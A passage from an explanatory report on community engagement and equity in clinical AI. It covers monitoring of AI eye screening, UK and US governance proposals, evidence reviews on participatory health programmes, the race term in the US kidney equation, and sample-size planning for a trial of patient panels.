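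Trust in AI results differed sharply by race. Of the 20 Black patients, 5 trusted an AI result as much as one from a health professional, compared with 14 of 31 white patients and 18 of 24 Hispanic patients. The groups are small, and Rustam and colleagues present the differences as ideas for further research. All the patients were already attending an eye clinic, so the survey left out people who avoid eye care. A member of the research team also read the questions aloud, which may have led some patients to speak more favorably of the camera out of politeness.

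A clinic could check directly whether patients understand the test. Staff could first tell them that software alone will read the photographs, which diseases it can't detect and what happens after each result. They could then ask a few patients from each language group to repeat this in their own words before the test. If many people in one group get it wrong, community representatives could help rewrite the explanation. This would cost little, and it would have added usefully to the Chicago team's work on its leaflet.

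### What a clinic has to monitor

A system that works well at launch may perform worse later if the clinic buys a new camera, the manufacturer updates the software, or the mix of patients changes. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in British hospitals, reports that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the East Perth figures show how much one site can differ from the rest.

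Chen and Chen want programmes to report each step as a share of the one before, so that a good figure at one step can't hide a loss at the next. An eye-screening programme could report the measures below, each broken down by group.

| Measure | When the clinic can know it | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible people screened | Each month | People with diabetes who have no doctor |
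| Share of photographs that the software can't read | The same day | Patients who give up during repeated attempts |
| Referral completion | Within a few months | Patients who go to another clinic |
| Share of referrals that were false | When the specialist reports back | Referred patients who never attend |
| Share of cases missed | Only if someone rechecks people the software cleared | Everyone who isn't rechecked |

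Missed cases are the hardest to monitor because the clinic normally learns nothing more about the people it sends home. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the software cleared 812, including 16 (about 2%) who had the disease. If sensitivity fell by ten percentage points in one group, about 3.4% of the people cleared in that group would have the disease. Human graders would have to recheck about 850 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A large programme can do this within months, but a single clinic might need years. Clinics that use the same software would detect the change sooner by pooling their results.

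The other measures are quicker to collect but still vary by chance. If a clinic refers 100 people from a group each year and half of them attend, the attendance rate can easily move by ten percentage points from one year to the next by chance alone. A community panel that reviews these figures needs a statistician to tell it which changes are probably noise.

Complaints can reveal problems that do not show up in the numbers, such as a confusing letter, an appointment at an impossible hour or a rude member of staff. They are a poor way to find missed disease, because a patient whom the software wrongly cleared may have no reason to complain until much later. Patients also cannot complain about the software unless they know that it read their photograph.

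### Who can hear complaints and stop the system

Somebody has to act on these findings, and the clinic that uses a system, the regulator that allows its sale and the community it serves could each have the power to stop it. Recent proposals strengthen the clinic and the regulator much more than the community.

The Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) framework guides hospitals and other care providers in checking an AI product for risks to equity, from choosing a problem to solve through to monitoring the product and, if necessary, withdrawing it. Such frameworks are voluntary. They can prompt a hospital to ask patients for their views, but the hospital still decides how much power to give them.

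*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) also addresses health system leaders, because they decide which tools to buy, use and monitor. Runquist urges them to set up governance before a system goes live, demand openness from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. He supplies a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses, and suggests a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poorer patients. This is useful for a provider like UI Health, which may have little money for monitoring. A hospital whose contract doesn't let it see results by group or leave early may find it difficult to act on a problem. Runquist also considers how this advice holds up as US federal requirements narrow, which leaves more of the responsibility with each hospital.

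In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including clinical AI. An independent commission that it set up published recommendations in September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones:

- New AI models would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation as they proved safe in use.
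- Monitoring would continue for as long as a product was in use.
- The public could search for safety information about a particular product, including reports of harm.
- The MHRA would gain stronger powers of enforcement.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants patients to have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard. It also wants improvements to Yellow Card, the UK's scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices. Manufacturers would have a process for reporting a decline in performance and could face fines for breaking the law. Contracts would divide responsibilities between manufacturer and provider, so that front-line staff don't carry all of them.

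The commission also treats health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. If regulators adopt that view, they could count a large gap in missed cases between ethnic groups as a safety problem, even when average performance looks good. The public appears to agree. Workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York produced five principles, one of which was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

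The government has not yet said which of these recommendations it will adopt. Monitoring also takes staff, and Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that ran the public research, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the capacity and skills to do it.

The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, published its own paper, *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS*, the same month, following a meeting of national organisations in July. *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (NHS Race and Health Observatory, 2026) calls for patients from diverse communities to take part early. The Observatory also wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI, according to *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*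 (Bone, 2026). It can't impose these requirements itself, but they would be stronger than a voluntary framework because a hospital couldn't drop them when money was short.

In November 2026, the MHRA published a plan for involving patients until 2030 in its work on medicines safety, medical devices and emerging technologies (Patient Safety Learning, *MHRA Patient and Public Involvement and Engagement Plan 2026-2030 (5 November 2026)*, 2026). In the *Patient and Public Involvement and Engagement Plan 2026-2030* (MHRA, 2026), the agency's leaders promise to hear from a broader range of people and to be more open about how their views affect decisions. A committee of the agency's board will oversee progress. Showing people what their advice changed would answer one of the most common complaints about engagement, though being heard by a regulator does not give patients a vote on whether a product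 stays in use.

| Proposal | What patients would gain | Who could stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| HEAAL | Checks for inequity by their care provider | The provider |
| Runquist's four imperatives | Disparities made visible | Leaders of the health system |
| MHRA's commission | Safety information, notice that AI is in use, access to redress | The MHRA, with stronger powers |
| Observatory's paper | Early involvement and mandatory anti-racism requirements | No new power for patients in its published summary |
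| MHRA's involvement plan | A voice in the regulator's decisions and an account of its effect | The MHRA |

None of these arrangements clearly lets patients or a community board switch a system off. The strongest community powers described so far concern data, as with the Cherokee Nation's right to approve research. A clinic could give a community similar power over the system's use by including it in the agreement for introducing the software. For example, a community board could have the right to suspend automatic results if the share of unreadable photographs in one group stayed at twice the clinic's average for three months, or if the clinic failed to supply results by group.

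The main objection is that switching off a flawed system can also harm people. If a board stopped the software and the clinic went back to ordinary referrals, many patients might not be tested at all, since few of the young people in the ACCESS trial completed such referrals. Those with the least time and money would probably be the first to miss out. Stopping the software hastily because of a few cases could do more harm than the fault itself.

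Because of this objection, the clinic should plan the alternative in advance. It could keep taking photographs and send them to human graders while the manufacturer investigates, as Thai clinics did with images that the software couldn't read. Results would take longer, and the Rwandan trial suggests that fewer people would then attend referral appointments, so the clinic would need to phone those it referred. Doctors should still be able to halt the system immediately if they think it is unsafe. The board's power would matter most in less urgent cases, where the software is safe on average but one group consistently benefits less.

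## Judging whether engagement made care more equal

Panels and community boards take time and money, so a hospital could reasonably ask whether they make care more equal. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without engagement, measuring health or access to care separately for each group of patients.

### What would count as proof

If more people keep their eye appointments after a clinic sets up a patient panel, the cause might be the panel, new software or an extra receptionist. Similar clinics without a panel would show how much attendance would have risen anyway. Researchers also need to look at each patient group separately, because average attendance can rise while the gap between groups stays the same. The table shows three possible results of an invented trial.

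| Referral completion | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics without a panel | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Clinics with a panel, result A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Clinics with a panel, result B | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Clinics with a panel, result C | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Result A helps both groups but leaves the gap at 20 points. Result C halves the gap only because fewer people in the better-off group see a doctor, so it should not count as a success. The conclusion also depends on the measure. Under result A, the ratio of the better-off group's rate to the other group's falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so a team that reported ratios could say that inequality had fallen. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results, and publish each group's rate along with the gap.

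Much of the literature isn't specific enough for judging whether engagement made care more equal. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, a 2026 review of 166 articles, found that only 13% defined health equity or inequity.

### A missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared patients' health or access to care between clinical AI built or introduced with engagement and similar AI without it. Researchers devised the corrected targets for chronic illness and knee pain, and the eye screening trials varied the speed or place of the test, not the engagement. Remfry and colleagues call the idea that wider involvement leads to fairer results an assumption, and note that there are few practical examples in health care.

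Two studies come close to testing whether engagement makes care more equal. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* proposes a way to incorporate community views into AI development, but it is a simulation and involved no patients. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* reports a randomised trial whose research question was proposed by a community member. The trial tested lessons for people who ask a chatbot about their health, so it can't show whether engagement improves a clinical system.

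A relevant study could exist but not be described as engagement. In *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*, O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues (2015) gathered trials from outside AI and estimated that ordinary search methods would have missed more than a quarter of them, because papers often don't mention engagement in their titles or summaries.

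### Reviews of engagement in health AI

*Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 0.2% of papers on health AI describe community involvement. That percentage is based on 21 such papers among an estimated 10,880, and both of those numbers are unreliable.

To get the figure of 21, Loftus and colleagues searched three medical databases for clinical studies of AI whose title or summary contained "community" or "rural" and also a form of "engage" or "involve". A paper about designing software "with patients" could easily lack those words and be missed. The search produced 86 records, or 45 without duplicates. To estimate the total, they used a broader search that produced 20,791 records and assumed it had the same proportion of duplicates as the smaller one. They did not check how many of the remaining papers described a health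 AI system.

Loftus and colleagues counted a study as community engagement if it used data from outside academic hospitals, and 20 of the 21 studies qualified only in this way. One analysed 158,714 Twitter posts from state Medicaid agencies and the organisations that manage their care. Another used retinal images to detect diabetes, and qualified because its healthy comparison group came from an existing community study. People in these studies supplied data, but nothing suggests that they influenced what the researchers did with it.

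The remaining paper described a model that searches children's medical records for signs of likely abuse. Its stakeholders were community paediatricians and county child protection staff. As the review describes them, none of the 21 papers involved patients or families in design. If engagement means more than supplying data, the 0.2% figure is too high based on these papers, although the narrow search probably missed others.

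A newer review, *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026), used better search terms and found more participation, but very little of it involved AI. The review found 40 studies, published between 2010 and 2025, in which patients, carers or the public helped to shape digital tools for cancer care.

| Feature | Studies out of 40 |
|---|---|
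| Used AI or similar data-driven methods | 2 |
| Involved people in design and early development | 32 |
| Involved people in introducing the tool | 10 |
| Involved people in governance or monitoring after launch | 0 |
| Involved clinicians | 25 |
| Involved caregivers | 10 |

Most of the tools in the review were ordinary apps, websites and telehealth services. Very few of the studies measured trust, fairness or transparency, so the review can't show whether participation improved any of them. It also couldn't have compared projects with and without participation, because it excluded all studies without participation.

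The count of zero for governance covers only published cancer research, and a hospital might have a patient on its AI committee without publishing a paper about it.

### Trials from public health

There is much more evidence outside AI. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues pooled 131 controlled trials of programmes for disadvantaged groups, on subjects such as breastfeeding, drug use and heart disease. They expressed the results as d, the difference between the average outcomes of the programme and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's outcomes vary).

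For health behaviour, the effect size (d) was 0.33. If results follow a bell curve, a typical participant did better than about 63% of the comparison group. By a common conversion, an effect of this size would raise attendance from 40% to about 55%. For health outcomes such as weight or cholesterol, d was 0.16, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 47%. These are useful gains, although results varied far more between trials than chance would explain.

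The size of the effect seemed to depend on what community members did.

| Role of the community | d for health behaviour | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered the programme | 0.47 | 38 |
| Collaborated on its design | 0.32 | 16 |
| Identified the health need | 0.31 | 17 |
| Gave advice on its design | 0.25 | 27 |
| Other, including little engagement | 0.17 | 7 |

The differences between these rows could be due to chance. Trials in which community members delivered the programme were also smaller, and O'Mara-Eves and colleagues suspect that each participant in them received more individual attention. Still, clinical AI projects rarely offer the role with the largest effect. Their participants mostly advise on design, which is closer to the role with an effect of 0.25.

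Most of these trials compared a community programme with usual care, a waiting list or a different programme, so a good result could have come from the extra classes and visits, regardless of who planned them. Only 13 of the 131 trials had a comparison group that differed solely in whether community members took part. Their average effect was 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 in the other trials.

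That is the best evidence that engagement itself has an effect, but it is weaker than it looks. In both examples that O'Mara-Eves and colleagues give of such a comparison, a peer delivers the same material as a professional, so the comparison tests the effect of who delivers the material rather than who makes the decisions. The effect of engagement alone was also close to that of whole programmes, whereas one would expect whole programmes to have a larger effect if engagement were only one ingredient of their success. With 13 studies, the close match may be due to chance.

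It is also unclear how long the benefits last. In the 20 trials that measured behaviour again later, the average effect was 0.09, and the true value could well be zero. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues had too little data to test whether engagement reduced health inequalities. Most of the trials worked with a disadvantaged group, so they can show that the group's members did better but not whether those members caught up with other groups.

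Other reviews report high rates of success. In Cyril, Smith and colleagues (2015), *Exploring the role of community engagement*, 21 of 24 studies in disadvantaged groups had positive results. *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions* reported positive results for 19 of 21 programmes for Pacific peoples, though many were evaluated without random assignment. In *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research*, 13 of the 14 studies that measured outcomes found a significant effect in the desired direction, but the review warns that researchers may publish successes more readily than failures. None of the review's studies tested the effect of participation itself.

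Cyril and colleagues also report that 14 of their studies showed a reduction in health inequalities, based on improvements among disadvantaged people. Without the same figures for everyone else, we can't tell whether the gap shrank, stayed the same or grew.

Larger or stricter studies can give less favourable results. *Community participation in health services development, implementation, and evaluation* includes a UK trial with 10,412 adults, in which local partners helped to plan, promote and deliver a physical activity programme. The programme did not raise the odds that people met exercise guidelines. *The use of co-production, co-design and co-creation to mobilise knowledge* found that none of the studies it covered measured specific health outcomes, although one reported fewer missed appointments.

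Engagement can also do harm, which a trial that counted only benefits would miss. Cyril and colleagues cite research in which repeated rounds of consultation left some people exhausted, out of pocket and disappointed. In another study, payments to participants led others in the group to bully ethnic minority members.

### Women's groups in India

Better evidence on the degree of engagement comes from India, where more than six million women's groups meet to save money, learn about health or organise locally. *Community interventions with women's groups to improve women's and children's health* (Desai, Misra and colleagues, 2020) sorts 21 of the more rigorous experiments by how much say the groups had.

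| Role of the group | Experiments | With positive effects |
|---|---|---|
| Received information | 7 | 2 |
| Gave views on priorities and actions | 2 | 1 |
| Set priorities or actions as partners | 12 | 9 |

Advocates of power-sharing would predict this pattern. But with so few experiments, a difference as large as the one between the first and last rows would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experiments also covered different problems, from malaria to marital violence. Successful programmes tended to use a wider range of methods, so the degree of participation may not be the only reason they did better.

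The most impressive results concern newborn deaths. In several rural areas, women met to identify problems around birth, chose how to address them and involved the rest of the village. Two randomised trials and one other controlled study found that newborn deaths fell by about 30%. Among more marginalised families, the odds of a newborn dying fell by 59%. This is a rare sign that a participatory programme helped most where need was greatest. Elsewhere in their review, Desai and colleagues did not compare effects across subgroups because too few studies reported them.

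A similar programme in Mumbai had no effect on newborn deaths. It reached only 8% of women of childbearing age, and 30% of the population moved each year. The rural groups reached more than 55% of the women they aimed to reach. Survival in the city also depended more on the quality of hospital care, which the programme couldn't change. In the villages, women could act on their decisions, for instance by wrapping a newborn to keep it warm.

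In eye screening, a community group can arrange lifts to the clinic or persuade a nervous neighbour to go, but it can't provide an eye doctor where there isn't one.

### Why the results may not carry over to algorithms

Most public health programmes work by changing what people do. Advice about breastfeeding may be more convincing from a neighbour than from a nurse, and the neighbour gives it in person. However, a patient referred by eye-screening software will probably never meet the members of its community panel or know that the panel existed.

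Many decisions about clinical AI aren't about persuasion at all, and a panel's enthusiasm can't supply records or photographs that a project lacks.

The public health trials are therefore most relevant to the last of the five routes, greater trust and use. They give some reason to expect that attendance would rise if community members phoned patients after a positive result or went with them to the clinic. They provide little evidence on whether a panel would choose a better target or threshold. They are also limited by age and setting, since the search for trials ended in 2011 and 86% of them took place in the United States. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues argue that the basic ideas of engagement have changed little since then, which is more convincing for a breastfeeding class than for software.

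### The race term in the US kidney equation

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood with an equation based mainly on the level of creatinine, a waste product. This equation is the closest case to clinical AI in which researchers have followed the effect on patients' care. It is a fixed formula that doesn't learn from data, but it raised many of the same problems. From 1999, the standard American version multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.21. Later versions used smaller increases.

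In the United States, a patient can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant before starting dialysis once their estimated kidney function is 20 or lower. A Black patient whose result would have been 17 without the adjustment for race got 20.6 and did not qualify, and the same happened to any Black patient whose unadjusted result was between about 16.5 and 20. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner when the calculation left out race.

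### What patients contributed

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question. According to the foundation's *NKF and ASN form joint task force*, the members included two patients alongside specialists in kidney disease, laboratory testing, social science and other fields. The foundation also announced a public forum for patients and families in January 2021 (*NKF/ASN Task Force on Reassessing the Inclusion of Race*). Titus reports in CAP Today that the task force heard 97 experts and took testimony from 450 people in the wider community, including students, clinicians and patients.

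In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; 'more work ahead'* (2021), Curtis Warfield, one of the patient members, described his role. He and Glenda Roberts, both transplant recipients, had to explain what patients understood about the calculation and "how it felt to have the two different calculations". This role was closer to consultation than to sharing in the technical decision, though as members they took part in the discussions. The task force did not vote on every issue, and no published tally shows whether the patients changed anyone's mind.

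In September 2021 the task force recommended a new kidney function equation without race. It is hard to credit its two patient members with that result, because debate about the race term had begun by 2017, and *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* traces the change to advocacy by communities and clinicians across many institutions. In a broad sense that advocacy was also engagement, since people outside the development team forced a change in a medical formula. But it didn't come from an invited panel, so a hospital can't reproduce it by setting one up.

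### What happened to transplants

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant rules, banned race-based estimates for transplant listing in July 2022. In January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their waiting lists who would have qualified earlier under a race-free calculation and credit them with the lost time.

HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) summarises a national study of 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received waiting-time credit. The median credit was 1.7 years, a large part of the average wait of three to five years. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy began.

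| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the policy began, per 1,000 listings | +5.3 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Later trend, per 1,000 listings each month | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The gap narrowed at the start and did not widen again, because the later decline was the same in both groups. The rate stayed highest for white patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The figures measure the effect of the credits, not of the new equation, which hospitals had started to use earlier.

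Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. In a second national analysis, reported by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, the share was 32% of Black listings in the first year.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) shows why. At a large Chicago transplant centre, 274 Black patients were on the list for review. Staff found the necessary evidence for 109 of them, but found no suitable old blood test in the centre's records for another 104. Of the rest, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the waiting list and 9 had died.

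A remedy based on old test results can't help someone whose kidney disease was first found in an emergency, because there is no earlier result to correct. Some of the missing tests probably exist in the files of family doctors or private laboratories, and Obayemi and colleagues suggest that hospitals employ navigators to help patients find them. A community organisation could do much of that work. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that centres differ in how consistently they have applied the policy. This variation would make it fairly easy to test whether such help raised the number of credits.

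Williams (2023) criticizes the new equation in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. He argues that the old one led to the same treatment advice for Black and other patients with the same directly measured kidney function. He also cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. Any of them who are ill could miss early treatment. The transplant study can't be used to check this, because it included only people already on the waiting list.

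The kidney case is strong evidence that correcting a biased formula can change who gets care. The United States measured the result by group, and OPTN (2024) set out in advance what it would monitor, including deaths among Black candidates on the waiting list. No clinical AI system described so far has had anything comparable. But the case is weak evidence that engagement made the difference, because there was no second task force without patients to compare, and the experts might well have reached the same conclusion alone.

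### Designing a trial

Researchers could test engagement directly with existing software. Suppose a health service is about to introduce the same eye-screening product, at the same threshold, in several dozen clinics. In half of them, chosen at random, a panel of patients and community representatives decides how staff explain results, book appointments and help with transport. In the others, managers make these decisions as usual. Both groups get the same budget, so that extra money can't explain any difference between them.

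The main outcome would be referral completion within six months. Researchers should count everyone referred, including people who can't be reached by phone, and check regional records for visits to other clinics. In the Australian clinics, researchers couldn't reach nearly half of the people referred, so the true completion rate was very uncertain.

Referral completion can fall, though, even when more patients see an eye doctor. A good panel might persuade people who had always stayed away to come for screening, and they may find it harder to attend a second appointment. If a clinic refers 100 people and 40 attend, completion is 40%. If the panel leads to 50 more referrals and 15 of those people attend, completion falls to 37%, although 15 more patients have seen an eye doctor. The trial should therefore also report how many people see an eye doctor for every 1,000 with diabetes on the clinic's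 list.

To detect a rise in completion from 40% to 50%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, the number of referred people needed in each arm is:

n = 7.85 × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 7.85 comes from the chosen statistical power and significance level. The formula treats patients as independent, but people at one clinic share the same staff and bus routes, so their results tend to be similar. If each clinic refers 50 people and the correlation within clinics is 0.02, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. That makes about 760 people from 16 clinics in each arm. A correlation of 0.05 would raise it to about 1,330 people, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation would be worthwhile.

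Ten points is a plausible target because it is slightly smaller than the effect O'Mara-Eves and colleagues found when communities advised on a programme's design, and because delivering results faster had an effect of about 12 points in Rwanda.

This trial would show whether panels raise attendance overall, but showing that they make it more equal is much harder. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many people as detecting a ten-point change in overall attendance. Each group has only half the participants, which doubles the statistical uncertainty (variance) of its result. The change in the gap combines both groups' results, which doubles the variance again.

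| Change to detect | People per arm, if independent | People per arm, in clinics of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rises from 40% to 50% | 385 | 760 |
| Completion rises from 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 3,030 |
| Gap between two groups changes by 10 points | 1,540 | 3,050 |
| Gap between two groups changes by 5 points | 6,120 | 12,100 |

For the gaps, the last column assumes that each clinic serves mainly one group. If both groups use every clinic, some of the differences between clinics cancel out, and roughly 1,500 to 2,300 people per arm would be enough to detect a ten-point change. An unequal split would raise the number again. These figures count only people who were referred. In the earlier example, the software referred 188 of every 1,000 people screened. At that rate, a trial with 3,050 referrals per arm would have to screen about 16,000 people in each. A single hospital would not see that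 many people, though the London programme does within months.

Some communities may object to a trial that denies half the clinics a panel. Researchers can instead give every clinic a panel eventually and choose the starting order at random, so that the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison. The UK exercise trial used this method. People who regard participation as a democratic right may still say that it needs no trial, and they are correct that a trial isn't needed to justify it as a right. But if a hospital promises that participation will make care fairer, a trial can test that claim.

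Adding a third group of clinics, where the panel only gives advice, would help show whether the power to decide matters or whether being consulted is enough. The study would need half as many people again, or more if the expected difference between advising and deciding is small.

None of this would test whether engagement improves the software itself. Researchers would have to compare development teams to do that, as in the experiment suggested earlier for choosing a target. Suppose ten of twenty teams had a community panel, and researchers ran all the finished models on one large set of photographs. It would be easy to test the models on thousands of photographs, but having only 20 teams would still limit the experiment's precision. If the gap in sensitivity between two groups of patients typically varied by three percentage points from team to team, the experiment could reliably detect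 an average benefit of about four points but would probably miss anything smaller.
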